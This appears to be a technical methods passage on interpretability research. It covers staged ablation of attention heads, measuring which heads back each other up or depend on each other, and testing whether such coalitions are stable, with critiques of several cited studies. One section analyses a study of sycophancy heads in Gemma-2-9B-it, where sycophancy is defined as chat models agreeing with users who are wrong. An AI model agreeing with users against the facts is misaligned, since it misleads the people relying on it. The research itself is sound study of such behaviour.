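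Another good test would be to strengthen the signal to a dose of 2. A backup head that responds like a switch should still have no effect, while one that responds linearly should begin to work against the answer. Neither paper reports this experiment, since Ahmad and colleagues only lowered the dose from its normal level and Gong and colleagues only scaled the name movers down.

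## Removing heads in stages and following the coalitions

CoAx removes one set of heads and then measures each remaining head once. Progressive ablation repeats that step, and researchers have already published most of the methods it needs. They have removed heads in ranked order since at least 2019, and some recompute the ranking as they go. One study has matched groups of MLP neurons from layer to layer. A full procedure has to combine these methods, remeasure pair interactions after each removal, and match groups of heads between stages. Nobody seems to have tested the last two steps.

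### The steps

1. With every head under study in place, measure v, the damage from ablating each head, and the interaction of each pair.
2. Group the heads. The simplest rule links two heads when their interaction is positive and larger than nearly all the interactions between random pairs. Each connected set of heads is then a complementary group. List separately the heads that substitute for members of a group.
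3. Remove one head or a small batch.
4. Measure v, the damages and the interactions again among the remaining heads.
5. Regroup the heads and match the new groups to the old ones.
6. Repeat until v is close to its value with every head ablated. Then return to the intact model and try a different order.

Removing heads one at a time takes fewer evaluations because each stage reuses results from the previous one. If the experimenter removes head r, the previous stage's ablation of r and i together already gives the damage from then ablating head i, so only the new pairs need evaluating. Following 30 heads to the end of one removal order takes 4,526 evaluations. Following all 144 heads of GPT-2 small takes 497,785, or about a day and a half at a quarter of a second each. Removing ten heads at a time cuts this to about 56,000 evaluations and four hours, but the experimenter can no longer tell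 which of the ten caused a change.

If the shortlist has twelve heads and every combination of them has already been scored, removing heads in stages needs no new evaluations, because the table of scores covers every stage of all 479 million possible removal orders.

Near the end of any removal order, every group will seem to vanish. Once the logit difference is close to its floor, removing another head can't do much more damage, so damages and interactions all shrink towards zero. Changes at that point are weak evidence about the groups.

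### A four-head example

Suppose heads A and B together contribute 3 points of logit difference. If either is missing, head C contributes 2 points instead. Head D always adds 1. The table gives the measurements before any removal and after each of three alternative first removals.

| | Intact | C removed | A removed | D removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Damage from A | 1 | 3 | – | 1 |
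| Damage from B | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Damage from C | 0 | – | 2 | 0 |
| Damage from D | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Interaction of A and B | +1 | +3 | – | +1 |
| Interaction of A and C | −2 | – | – | −2 |
| Interaction of B and C | −2 | – | 0 | −2 |

In the intact model, A, B and D look equally important and C looks irrelevant. The pair interactions partly correct this by showing that A and B are complements and that C is a substitute for each of them. But the interaction of +1 between A and B greatly understates how much they depend on each other, because C makes up 2 of the 3 points lost when the pair fails.

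Removing C leaves the score at 4. The damage from ablating A or B rises from 1 to 3, and their interaction rises to +3, so each is now useless without the other. Both numbers rise because the model has lost C as a fallback, while A and B themselves work as before.

Removing A has the opposite effect on the pair. B can contribute nothing without A, so its damage falls to 0, while C's damage becomes 2. The interaction between B and C goes from −2 to 0, because they were substitutes only when A was present to let B do what C does.

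Removing D lowers the score by 1 and changes nothing else. The same test is a useful check on real data, since removing a head that interacts with no other head should leave every group unchanged.

We can calculate the new damages from the old interactions using the formula for conditional effects. After C is removed, for example, the damage from A is 1 − (−2) = 3. The new interactions have to be measured, because the earlier measurements don't determine them. The interaction of A and B is 1 with C present and 3 with C absent, and the difference, −2, is the three-way interaction of A, B and C. Remeasuring pairs at each stage therefore detects some of the interactions among three or more heads without searching every triple.

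### Choosing a removal order

A fixed ranking takes the least compute, because the experimenter scores all the heads once and removes them in order of score. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) did this, scoring each head by how sensitive the model is to a small change in a multiplier on that head's output. Its stated reason was to avoid a combinatorial search. The alternative is to rescore the remaining heads after each removal. In the example, the two approaches give quite different curves, with ties broken alphabetically.

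| Rule | Order | v after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 removals |
|---|---|---|
| Most damaging first, fixed | A, B, D, C | 4, 3, 3, 2, 0 |
| Most damaging first, re-ranked | A, C, D, B | 4, 3, 1, 0, 0 |
| Least damaging first, fixed | C, A, B, D | 4, 4, 1, 1, 0 |
| Least damaging first, re-ranked | C, D, A, B | 4, 4, 3, 0, 0 |

The fixed ranking that starts with the most damaging head leaves C until last, because C did no damage when removed from the intact model, and half the score remains after the other three heads are removed. Re-ranking moves C to second place once A is removed. Starting with the least damaging head removes backups early, which makes the heads they backed up look indispensable. Removing the important heads first is therefore better for finding backups, while removing the backups first is better for seeing how tightly the main heads depend on each other.

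Much of the published work on re-ranking aims to make models smaller, so it removes the least important head each time. In *Greedy-Gnorm*, Guo and Sheridan (2026) score each head by multiplying the sizes of the gradients for its query, key and value matrices. They remove the lowest-scoring head, recompute every score and repeat, because they argue that each removal leaves the old scores out of date. In BERT, an older text model from Google, they kept about 20% of the heads and still had 90.08% accuracy, compared with 96.82% before pruning. Greedy-Gnorm beat both random removal and a ranking by attention entropy, which measures how widely a head spreads its attention. Both alternatives differ from it in the score as well as the re-ranking, so this result doesn't show that re-ranking helped. Comparing Greedy-Gnorm with a fixed ranking, computed once from the same gradient score, would test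 that directly.

*Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) uses ablation instead of gradients. It temporarily switches off each remaining head in turn, measures the effect on a validation score, permanently removes one head and then repeats the process. This comes closest to the staged procedure because every measurement is a conditional effect. However, it measures only single heads, so it would show that the damage from removing A had risen to 3, but not that A now depends entirely on B.

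The third option is to use many random orders. Removing A lowers the score by 0, 1 or 3 points, depending on which heads have already been removed. The average drop over all 24 orders is 5/6, which is A's Shapley value. B has the same average, D has 1 and C has 4/3. C therefore ranks highest, although ablating it in the intact model does not change the score. Removing a head with no interactions changes the score by the same amount in every order. D always lowers it by exactly 1, while the effects of the other three heads vary. Random orders can thus identify which heads interact with others, using only n evaluations per order, but finding their partners requires pair measurements.

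*Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) estimated these averages for a multilingual model by random sampling and removed heads in a fixed order based on them. Removing the first six heads improved the model. Across all levels of pruning, the best version of the method was 5.8 points better than random removal but only 0.6 better than a gradient ranking. Its advantage over the gradient ranking was largest, at 12.2 points, when 44% of the model's capacity remained. A Shapley value accounts for what a head does when others are missing, which may explain why the method helped most in the middle of the process. But because it is a single number per head, it can't show how the head's role changes as heads are removed in a particular order.

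Any removal order should be based on measurements of what heads do, not on where they attend. In a 448-head model that reads multiple-choice options, discussed below, there was a correlation of 0.01 between how much a head attended to an option's name and how much removing that head weakened the name's influence.

### What a performance curve leaves out

Most published studies report staged removal as a curve of performance against the number of heads removed. A single curve can't provide evidence that heads interact, because heads that don't interact could always have produced the same curve. For example, four independent heads worth 1, 0, 1 and 2 points, removed in that order, would produce the curve 4, 3, 3, 2, 0 in the first row of the table. The same is true of any curve, because each drop can be treated as the fixed contribution of the head removed at that point.

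Different states of the model can also produce the same point on the curve. The score is 3 after removing either A or D, but removing A breaks up the pair of A and B and leaves the model relying on C, while removing D leaves the pair intact and C as a dormant backup. A flat stretch can be just as misleading, because removing C first leaves the score at 4 but triples the damage from removing A or B next.

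Two removal orders are enough to detect an interaction if they remove the same head at different stages. Removing A lowers performance by 1 point when it goes first and by 3 points when it goes right after C. If the heads were independent, the drop would be the same in both orders.

Studies usually test whether a ranking found important heads by comparing the curve from removing heads in ranked order with curves from random orders. *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World* (2026) did this for an image model with 128 decoder heads that completes an illusory square. Ranked removal generally did more harm than the average of 20 random orders. The paper used the same images to rank and test the heads, so the advantage is partly due to selection, and it limits its conclusion to those images.

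*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026), a comparison of attention heads with human brain activity, used stages that grow from 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 heads up to 5,120. Growing stages suit large models, where the first few removals need the closest tracking. The paper's reference band comes from five random orders, each followed from beginning to end. If one of them removes a crucial head early, every later point on that curve is also low, so the points in the band aren't independent. The random orders also aren't matched by layer to the ranked heads.

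### Matching groups from one stage to the next

To say that a group has survived a stage, an experimenter needs a measure of overlap. The usual one is Jaccard overlap, the number of heads two groups have in common divided by the number in either:

$$J(G,H) = \frac{|G \cap H|}{|G \cup H|}$$

The similarity score runs from 0 for groups with nothing in common to 1 for identical groups. Ablated heads have to be removed from the old group before the two groups are compared. Otherwise, a group of four that loses one head to ablation and keeps the other three would score only 3/4.

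Jaccard overlap is ½ whether a group loses half its members or doubles in size. Chowdhury and colleagues used two numbers to separate such cases when they followed coalitions of MLP neurons from one layer to the next. For two coalitions in adjacent layers, α is the share of the earlier one's output that flows into the later one, and β is the share of the later one's input that comes from the earlier one. The coalition persists if both are high and disappears if both are low. Low α with high β means a split, and high α with low β means a merger. They choose which coalitions to compare by maximum-weight matching, which pairs each coalition with at most one in the next layer to maximize the total strength of the links.

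Their results are weak evidence about how coalitions behave, and they call the analysis exploratory. At most 12.1% of coalitions persisted from one layer to the next, between 47% and 78% vanished, and mergers never exceeded 0.5%. Mergers may be so rare because of the method. They set the cutoffs at 0.7 for high and 0.1 for low, so a merger counts only if the matched coalition supplies less than a tenth of the new one's input. When two coalitions merge, the matched one will usually supply around half. Their printed formula for link strength also has an error, because it looks up each neuron's connections in a matrix whose columns stand for dimensions of the residual stream, not neurons.

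The rule itself is easy to adapt to stages of ablation, and the adapted version doesn't need the faulty formula. Let G be an old group without its removed heads, and H a new group. Then

$$\alpha = \frac{|G \cap H|}{|G|}, \qquad \beta = \frac{|G \cap H|}{|H|}$$

so α is the share of the surviving members that ended up in H, and β is the share of H that came from G. Jaccard overlap follows from the two, since 1/J = 1/α + 1/β − 1. A cutoff of ½ works better here than 0.7 and 0.1, which leave everything in between unclassified. If the groups at each stage don't overlap, at most one new group can hold more than half of an old one.

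Suppose the old groups are {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} and {6, 7}, and after the next removal the new ones are {1, 2, 3, 6, 7} and {4, 5}.

| Old group | New group | J | α | β | Transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} | {1, 2, 3, 6, 7} | 0.43 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Persists |
| {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} | {4, 5} | 0.40 | 0.4 | 1 | Splits off |
| {6, 7} | {1, 2, 3, 6, 7} | 0.40 | 1 | 0.4 | Merges in |
| {6, 7} | {4, 5} | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

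Heads 4 and 5 have left the large group, and heads 6 and 7 have joined it. Maximum-weight matching on Jaccard overlap instead pairs the old large group with {4, 5} and the old small group with {1, 2, 3, 6, 7}, because those overlaps sum to 0.80, while pairing large with large and small with small gives only 0.43. Matching is convenient for keeping group labels consistent over many stages, but the full table of α and β is a better guide to what happened.

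The record for each group should include the size and sign of its interactions as well as its members, because removing a head can change how the remaining heads interact even if they stay grouped together. In the four-head example, removing C gives α = β = 1 for the pair of A and B, so the pair persists, but its interaction triples. In the earlier example of a behaviour that needs any two of three heads, removing one head turns the other two from substitutes into complements.

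A group can also disappear for two reasons that need separate labels. If the experimenter removes A, the pair disappears because it has lost a member, as expected of complements. If a group disappears while all its members remain, it must have depended on the removed head, which was not a member.

### Six heads and ten heads in a study of sycophancy

Few papers compare the joint effect of ablating a group of heads with the sum of the separate effects as the group grows. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) make this comparison for sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with users who are wrong. They presented 948 situations with social pressure to agree to Gemma-2-9B-it and instructed it to play someone who seeks harmony, seeks approval or avoids conflict. They ablated the six heads they considered most important, then the top ten, and measured the KL divergence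 from the unablated model.

| Persona | Six heads: joint, sum, ratio | Ten heads: joint, sum, ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks harmony | 0.0057, 0.0322, 0.18 | 0.0696, 0.0723, 0.96 |
| Seeks approval | 0.0023, 0.0138, 0.17 | 0.0519, 0.0350, 1.48 |
| Avoids conflict | 0.0041, 0.0170, 0.24 | 0.0606, 0.0479, 1.27 |

Jain and colleagues conclude from the low ratios that the six heads compensate for each other almost entirely when all six are ablated together. This is doubtful, because a head can compensate for another only while it is still there. By the sign rule for damages, heads that back each other up would have a ratio above 1, and a ratio below 1 suggests complements. If all six heads were necessary for the same signal, the ratio would be exactly 1/6, or about 0.17, since removing any one of them would already destroy the signal.

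The measured ratios are strikingly close to that, but in KL divergence the ratio also depends on whether the heads push the output in the same direction, even if they don't interact. If k heads shift the logits by equal small amounts that simply add, and the average correlation between the shifts is r, then

$$\text{ratio} \approx 1 + (k-1)\,r$$

With six heads, a ratio of 0.18 requires an average correlation of about −0.16. Heads that mostly cancel each other out would produce it.

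The pair ablations favour cancellation. For the harmony-seeking persona, ablating head 9 of layer 22 alone gave a divergence of 0.008, but ablating it together with head 5 of layer 18 gave only 0.004, so removing the second head brought the output closer to the intact model's. Perfect complements can't produce this result, because removing both would do the same damage as removing either one. Ablating heads 3 and 9 of layer 22 together gave a divergence of 0.032. If both are among the top six, as seems likely, also removing the other four undid more than 80% of that damage.

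The same problem affects the pairs that Jain and colleagues call synergistic. They interpret the ratio of 1.74 for heads 3 and 9 as a sign of complementary computations. But two independent heads can reach a ratio of 2 in KL divergence, so 1.74 isn't evidence of any interaction.

The step from six heads to ten is the closest the paper comes to removing heads in stages. If the ten include the six, the extra four raised the divergence by 1.6 to 2.3 times the sum of their separate effects. The four may have been backups for the six, but an average correlation of only 0.05 among ten independent heads is enough to produce a ratio of 1.48. Ablating the four extra heads by themselves, and recording logit differences in the same runs, would show whether their effect depends on the other six.

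Removing all ten heads has only 1.6% to 4.4% of the effect of removing a full layer, so most of the computation happens outside these heads, however they are related.

### Removal curves with random comparisons

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, removed heads in stages to study why language models make the same mistakes as people on everyday problems. For example, both are better at working out directions relative to a distant city than relative to a nearby painting, although the logic is the same. To classify each head, Studdiford and Lupyan ran a problem but replaced the head's output with its output from a slightly different version. Some versions changed a detail that should affect the answer, such as "north" to "south", while others changed an irrelevant detail, such as "painting" to "mountain". They classified heads as content-sensitive if replacing the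 output had a larger effect in the irrelevant cases, and as abstraction-sensitive otherwise.

They then zeroed growing numbers of the top heads of each type in gemma-4-12b and measured how well the model's answers still tracked human accuracy. Removing even a few content-sensitive heads weakened the match, while removing abstraction-sensitive heads weakened it less than removing random ones. The pattern held when they combined 15 models, and they conclude that content-sensitive heads are what makes the models' answers resemble people's.

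Layer position could explain part of this result. Content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, where removals affect more of the model. Abstraction-sensitive heads come later, which would also explain why removing them did less damage than removing random heads. The random sets, five for each number of heads, were drawn from all the other heads in the model. Using random sets matched by layer would show whether layer position explains the difference. Because the ranking was fixed, the curves don't show whether the content-sensitive heads depend on each other or contribute separately.

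Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, give more detailed curves for Laya, a small model that chooses among options in a single pass. Each option has a name and a description. To find out which of the two the model relies on, they moved the names onto the wrong descriptions and counted how often it still chose the option with the right name, which they call the name shortcut. Using two sets of categories, they ranked all 448 heads by how much mean-ablating each one reduced the preference for the option with the right name. They then tested the ranking on two other sets, which avoids the selection problem in the illusory-square study.

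| Heads removed | Follows the name: ranked, random | Accuracy with correct names: ranked, random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 90.3% |
| 10 | 66.9%, 73.6% | 87.5%, 90.2% |
| 20 | 65.0%, 72.5% | 87.2%, 89.2% |
| 40 | 40.6%, 70.0% | 74.7%, 89.0% |
| 80 | 29.4%, 66.8% | 41.9%, 85.2% |

Removing the first 20 heads reduces use of the shortcut by 10 points, and removing the next 20 reduces it by another 24, although each head in the second group had a smaller effect when removed alone. Heads that substitute for one another would produce this pattern, because the remaining heads can carry the name until too few are left. Independent heads would also produce it, because a steady fall in the preference for the name changes few choices until the two options have nearly equal scores. Khan and colleagues measured that preference as a difference in scores for single heads. Measuring it after each stage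 and comparing the total change with the sum of the single-head effects would distinguish the two explanations.

General damage also increases as more heads are removed. With 80 heads gone, accuracy on ordinary questions has fallen to 41.9%. The shortcut rate is then 29.4%, close to the 27% expected from guessing, since half the test questions have five options and half have three. The random sets show that removing just any 80 heads would not have this effect, but at this stage the result provides little evidence about names in particular.

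Khan and colleagues got better results with a narrower intervention. In four middle layers, they blocked only the attention from each option's marker, the token where the model's score is read out, to that option's name. The shortcut fell from 75.0% to 19.4% and accuracy stayed at 90.0%. All 64 heads in those layers kept their other functions. Removing whole heads takes away everything they do, so late stages of removal can break a behaviour for reasons unrelated to the coalition under study. Once staged removal has narrowed down the layers, blocking particular attention links is a good way to check what the heads there contribute.

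## Telling stable coalitions from fragile ones

A measured interaction can change for two reasons. The estimate may be noisy, so that a new batch of prompts gives a different number even though the model hasn't changed. Or the coalition may depend on which other heads are present. Using more prompts reduces the noise, which makes this dependence easier to see but doesn't remove it.

Suppose heads a and b have an interaction of +0.4 in the intact model and +0.1 after head c is removed. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.2, the difference of 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.28 and could easily be noise. With 16 times as many prompts, the standard error of each estimate falls to 0.05, and that of the difference to about 0.07. A difference of 0.3 would then be more than four standard errors, so we could conclude that the interaction depends on c.

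Researchers have run most of the tests below on circuits, but nobody appears to have run the whole series on interactions between attention heads. The tests for noise come first, to confirm that an interaction exists before testing what it depends on.

### New prompts and bootstrap intervals

GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads. If no heads interacted, a test at the 5% threshold would still flag about 515 pairs. The largest of these false interactions would be around four standard errors from zero and would look convincing by itself.

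The experimenter should therefore find pairs on one set of prompts and confirm them on another. Retesting the 515 false pairs at the 5% level leaves about 26, and also requiring the same sign as before leaves about 13. That may still be too many, because if the search also found 30 real pairs and all passed, 13 of the 43 confirmed pairs would be false. It is safer to retest only the 20 strongest candidates and require a p-value below 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or less.

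A strict threshold on the original prompts (about 4.6 standard errors for 10,296 pairs) also controls false positives, but removing selection bias from the estimated interaction sizes requires new prompts.

To put an interval on a confirmed interaction, the experimenter first calculates the interaction for each prompt from that prompt's four scores. The bootstrap then draws the same number of prompts at random with replacement, averages their interactions, and repeats this a few thousand times. The interval is the middle 95% of these averages. The pair fails if the interval includes zero or lies on the wrong side of it. If the interaction averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts, it takes about 400 prompts to put the average four standard errors from zero.

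Prompts from one template tend to resemble each other, so the bootstrap should resample whole templates rather than individual prompts. For example, with 1,500 prompts from 15 templates and a standard deviation of 1 within templates and 0.3 between them, treating every prompt as independent gives a standard error of 0.027. Accounting for the templates gives 0.082, three times as large.

With enough prompts, almost any two heads that influence the same answer will show some interaction, so an interval that excludes zero may be weak evidence of a coalition. The experimenter should set a minimum interaction size in advance, for example based on matched control pairs.

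Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, applied the bootstrap to circuit discovery. They resampled the prompts 100 times and reran a gradient-based search each time, in GPT-2 small and two small Llama models. The resulting circuits had an average pairwise Jaccard overlap of only 0.56. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum overlap for calling a circuit stable.

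Noisy effects are only part of the explanation. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effect of each connection in GPT-2 small exactly, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. Averaging over 100 prompts reduces that to a standard error of about 5% of the mean. The gradient approximations were noisier, with standard deviations that often exceeded the mean. The searches then applied a cutoff, so a connection near it could drop out even if its estimated effect had barely changed.

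The circuits were also tiny, with between 3 and 33 connections across seven search settings on one Llama model. The lowest overlap with the median circuit, 0.071, is one shared connection out of 14. On IOI, these circuits disagreed with the full model's prediction on about 70% of prompts, so they were poor circuits to begin with. For coalitions, an interval on each interaction is more informative than a list of the selected heads.

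Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reduced some of this variation by changing how connections are scored. The standard method moves the input gradually from one prompt to another and multiplies a connection's total change in activation by the average gradient along the way. Their version multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in that step. Circuits from different samples of 1,000 prompts then overlapped at least as much as before, and often more, so some of the instability came from the estimator rather than the model. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to guarantee that a circuit stays the same when the dataset changes by a limited amount.

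Even with unlimited data, a search might not settle on one set of heads, because several circuits can fit the evidence equally well. Méloux and colleagues distinguish this problem, non-identifiability, from noise. Heads that can substitute for each other would cause it. If a search for a small sufficient set picks head a on half the resamples and head b on the other half, the experimenter should measure the interaction between a and b before attributing the difference to noise.

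Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a 16-head particle physics classifier and found six heads that kept 97.3% of its AUC, a measure on which random guessing scores about 0.5. This set ranked at the 96th percentile of random six-head sets. There are 8,008 possible six-head sets, so roughly 300 others may do as well.

### Changed templates and unrelated tasks

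The next test measures the interaction separately in each template. A coalition fails it if the interaction disappears or changes sign in some templates while the intervals remain narrow.

Wu and colleagues found circuits for 1,000 individual prompts that test subject-verb agreement (choosing "is" or "are") in GPT-2 small. The prompts fell into two groups of templates, and circuits overlapped heavily within each group but hardly at all between them. Circuits also depended on the template in Pythia-160M and in two other tasks, IOI and comparing years. They conclude that finding one complete circuit for a task may be impossible, since people can phrase the task in countless ways.

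Méloux and colleagues found a milder effect. Circuits from paraphrased prompts had an average overlap of 0.80, compared with 0.56 from resampling. The two averages cover different tasks, which may explain why rewording the prompts appears to matter less than resampling them. Méloux and colleagues also didn't paraphrase the prompts for agreement, the task where Wu and colleagues found two nearly separate groups, so the two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to.

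Both studies track which connections a gradient method selects. This is indirect evidence about coalitions, because two heads could keep interacting while the ranking of connections around them changes. Testing one pair of heads directly on 15 templates, with 50 prompts per template, takes only 3,000 runs of the model.

Wu and colleagues also suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. This definition may be useful for organising prompts, but it makes every circuit stable across its task by definition, so the experimenter has to choose the templates first to test a coalition.

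Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) give a good example of this test in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. They built an agreement circuit in Pythia-1B from one attention head and 18 MLP neurons, using sentences such as "The key to the cabinet". Mean-ablating the circuit removed 78% of the model's preference for the right verb on new sentences of this kind. The figure was 76% to 86% for sentences with a relative clause, 67% for sentences with nothing between subject and verb, and 73% for sentences from Wikipedia. The circuit failed on sentences with an adverb just before the verb.

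A coalition can be stable across templates because it matters for tasks in general. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using circuits for six tasks in five models. For each prompt, they took the 10% of attention heads and MLP blocks with the highest scores. A task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared for at least half of its prompts. The median share of a prompt's components that belonged to the task's circuit was 89%, so the circuits were consistent across prompts, but they weren't specific to their tasks. On average, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit.

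This is weaker evidence about attention heads than it appears. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of them MLP blocks, so the top 10% is about 23 components. MLP blocks made up more than 93% of the circuits in both Gemma models. Any two circuits chosen almost entirely from the same 26 blocks must share most of their components, whichever tasks they come from. But the test itself carries over well to coalitions. If ablating a coalition for IOI damages arithmetic just as much, the coalition is probably general-purpose.

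### Another ablation method and output measure

The experimenter then repeats the measurement with a different replacement for the ablated heads' outputs and a different score. The interaction should keep the same sign, though its size may change. An interaction that appears only under zero ablation, or in probability but not in the logit difference, may well be an artifact of the measurement.

Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with mean ablation, and the drops in accuracy had a correlation of 0.97 with those from zero ablation. This suggests that the two methods largely agree on which components matter, but they may agree less on interactions. Suppose two heads do damage of 1.0 each and 2.2 together under zero ablation, and 0.9 each and 1.7 together under mean ablation. The damages are nearly proportional, but the interaction (the sum of the separate damages minus the joint damage)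 changes from −0.2 to +0.1.

Changing the search method had a much larger effect. Li and Subramani compared the gradient method with relevance patching, which uses a modified gradient. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23. The gradient method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so the method influenced the result more than the task did. Agreement between two search methods would be encouraging, but disagreement is so common that it shouldn't count against a coalition that passes the ablation tests.

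### Outside heads and retention

The tests so far leave the rest of the model intact. To see whether a coalition depends on other heads, the experimenter removes some that don't belong to it and measures the interaction again. Retention is the interaction at that stage divided by the interaction in the intact model:

$$R_k = \frac{I_{C_k}(i,j)}{I_{C_0}(i,j)}$$

where C₀ contains all the other heads and Cₖ contains those still present at stage k. A retention of 1 means the interaction hasn't changed. If only head c is missing, it also means that the three heads i, j and c have no three-way interaction in that context.

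Retention is convenient for comparing coalitions of different strengths, but it is easy to misread.

| Interaction, intact | Interaction, later | Retention | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +3 | 3 | Two complements lost a backup, as when head C goes in the four-head example |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | Substitutes became complements |
| +0.4 | +0.2 | 0.5 | Complements now depend on each other half as much |
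| −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.5 | Substitutes now replace each other half as well |
| +0.02 | +0.30 | 15 | The intact interaction was close to zero |

A retention above 1 doesn't make a coalition "more than stable", and you can't tell from the ratio alone whether the heads are complements or substitutes. The last row is the most dangerous. If the intact interaction is 0.02 with a standard error of 0.05, it will be slightly above zero in some bootstrap samples and slightly below in others, so the retention will jump between large positive and large negative values. As a rule, a ratio has a finite 95% interval only if its denominator differs from zero at the 5% level.

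Three of the circuit studies ran into this problem. Wu and colleagues score a circuit by how far its effect, divided by the full model's effect, is from 1. For one prompt the score was 0.267 with 31 connections and about 80 with a larger circuit, although adding connections should lower it. The worst scores came mostly from prompts on which the full model's effect was close to zero. Without the division, the gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts than on others. Yao and colleagues left early checkpoints out of one head ranking because the model's preference was still near zero and the ratio was unstable.

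Rai and Ganguly's model judges whether a spray of particles came from a top quark. To score a head, they corrupted the input, restored that head's original output, and divided the resulting change by the difference between the original and corrupted runs. The corrupted inputs happened to look slightly more like top quarks than the originals, so the denominator was unexpectedly negative. A negative score therefore meant that restoring the head had made the model more confident in a top quark.

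The plain difference between the two interactions has none of these problems, so the experimenter should always report it with an interval. Retention is worth adding when the intact interaction is at least four standard errors from zero. It should be the ratio of the average interactions, not the average of the per-prompt ratios. If two prompts have intact interactions of 2 and 0.01 and later interactions of 1 and 0.2, the per-prompt ratios are 0.5 and 20, which average about 10, while the ratio of the averages is about 0.6.

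The choice of which heads to remove also matters. Removing random sets of heads from outside the coalition, matched by layer, tests whether the coalition survives ordinary damage. Removing known substitutes tests how strong it is without them. Control pairs should go through the same removals, because every interaction shrinks when the model is close to failing. If the coalition and the controls both have a retention of 0.3, the removal gives no evidence that the coalition is more or less stable than the controls.

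A full table of subset scores already includes the results of these removals. Aghilar and colleagues' ten-head IOI table gives much stronger evidence of stability for the duplicate-token and induction heads, which were never complements, than for the name movers, whose interactions changed sign between contexts. However, the extremes of 256 noisy estimates exaggerate how much an interaction varies, so the most extreme contexts need checking on new prompts.

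### Removing one member

For a pair, removing one head adds no information, because the interaction already determines how the other head's effect will change. In a coalition of three or more, the experimenter removes each head in turn and measures the interactions among the rest. The table shows the interaction between heads a and b for a behaviour worth one point.

| The behaviour needs | With c present | After c is removed |
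|---|---|---|
| All three heads | +1 | 0 |
| Any two of the three | −1 | +1 |
| Any one of the three | 0 | −1 |
| Both a and b; c is irrelevant | +1 | +1 |

A group that needs all its members will stop working when it loses one, and this doesn't mean the grouping is wrong. A member whose removal changes nothing, as in the last row, is a better sign of a problem. If that head also has no interaction with a or b, it was never part of the coalition.

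The first row also affects how to interpret the removal of outside heads, because some apparent dependence on context will come from an incomplete list of members. If the search had found only a and b, removing c would have given a retention of zero, and the pair would have looked fragile. The right response would be to add c to the group and test it again.

### Checkpoints and training seeds

A coalition that passes every test in one fully trained model may not exist earlier in training or in a model trained from a different random seed. Tigges and colleagues reported in 2024 that the heads that perform IOI in Pythia could change over training while the algorithm stayed similar. Yao and colleagues tracked such a change more closely for subject-verb agreement.

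They measured how much of the preference for the right verb disappeared when they mean-ablated a head, and how far it shifted when they inserted the head's output from a sentence with the opposite number. Each head's score is the smaller of the two. For Pythia-1B, using the same notation for heads as before:

| Training step | Head 15.7 | Head 15.2 | Head 13.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.4% | 30.7% | Under 4% |
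| 8,000 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

Two heads in the last layer contributed most at first, and then a head two layers earlier became the main contributor. This shift barely showed in the model's accuracy, which fell from 99.0% at step 2,000 to 94.8% at the end.

Yao and colleagues scored the heads one at a time, so we don't know whether heads 15.7 and 15.2 ever formed a coalition, or whether 15.7 and 13.7 were substitutes around step 8,000, when both mattered. Measuring those pairs at each saved checkpoint would be a natural next experiment.

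In ten training runs of Pythia-410M, the most important head changed between step 2,000 and the end in six runs, and the top three changed in all ten. By the end, the leading head's score ranged from 32% in one run to 88% in another. A single head in one model may therefore do what several heads do together in another, and the coalition in the second model would then have no counterpart in the first.

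Comparing head numbers across seeds is meaningless, because nothing in training makes head 5 of a layer in one run correspond to head 5 in another. Heads from different runs have to be matched by what they do. Within one run, each number always refers to the same head.

Matching by attention pattern is easy but may be unreliable, judging by Xu's results from saved checkpoints. In two models, ablating the heads that later attend to the first token was already harmful about 2 billion training tokens before that pattern formed. At another checkpoint, previous-token heads had a sharp attention pattern, but ablating them did no clear damage. Xu concludes that attention pattern and function are separate.

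Both results have other possible explanations. Xu used zero ablation, so the early damage could come from removing a constant output that later layers relied on. And removing a head that does its job can cause no damage if the head has capable backups. Even so, an attention pattern is not enough to establish whether a head has kept its role.

### When the members change and the role persists

Whether the agreement mechanism in Pythia-1B was stable depends on what one wants to claim about it.

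Claims about particular heads stop being true when those heads change function. Someone who chose head 15.7 to edit or monitor based on its score at step 2,000 would have the wrong head by the end. The same applies to findings such as "9.6 and 9.9 are substitutes".

If the claim is about how the model solves the task, a coalition can count as stable even when its member heads change. Throughout training, a few late heads carried the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb. A researcher who wants to know what kind of algorithm a model learns may not care which heads they were.

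The second answer is hard to refute. Any model that still gets the verb right must move the subject's number somehow, so "something performs this role" is nearly guaranteed to be true. A role is worth testing only if its description includes details that could turn out wrong, such as where the heads read from, what they write, and whether they are complements or substitutes. By that standard, the role in Pythia-1B changed a little. Head 15.7 took the number almost entirely from the subject's position. By the end of training, head 13.7 also took it from the preposition, with about half the effect.

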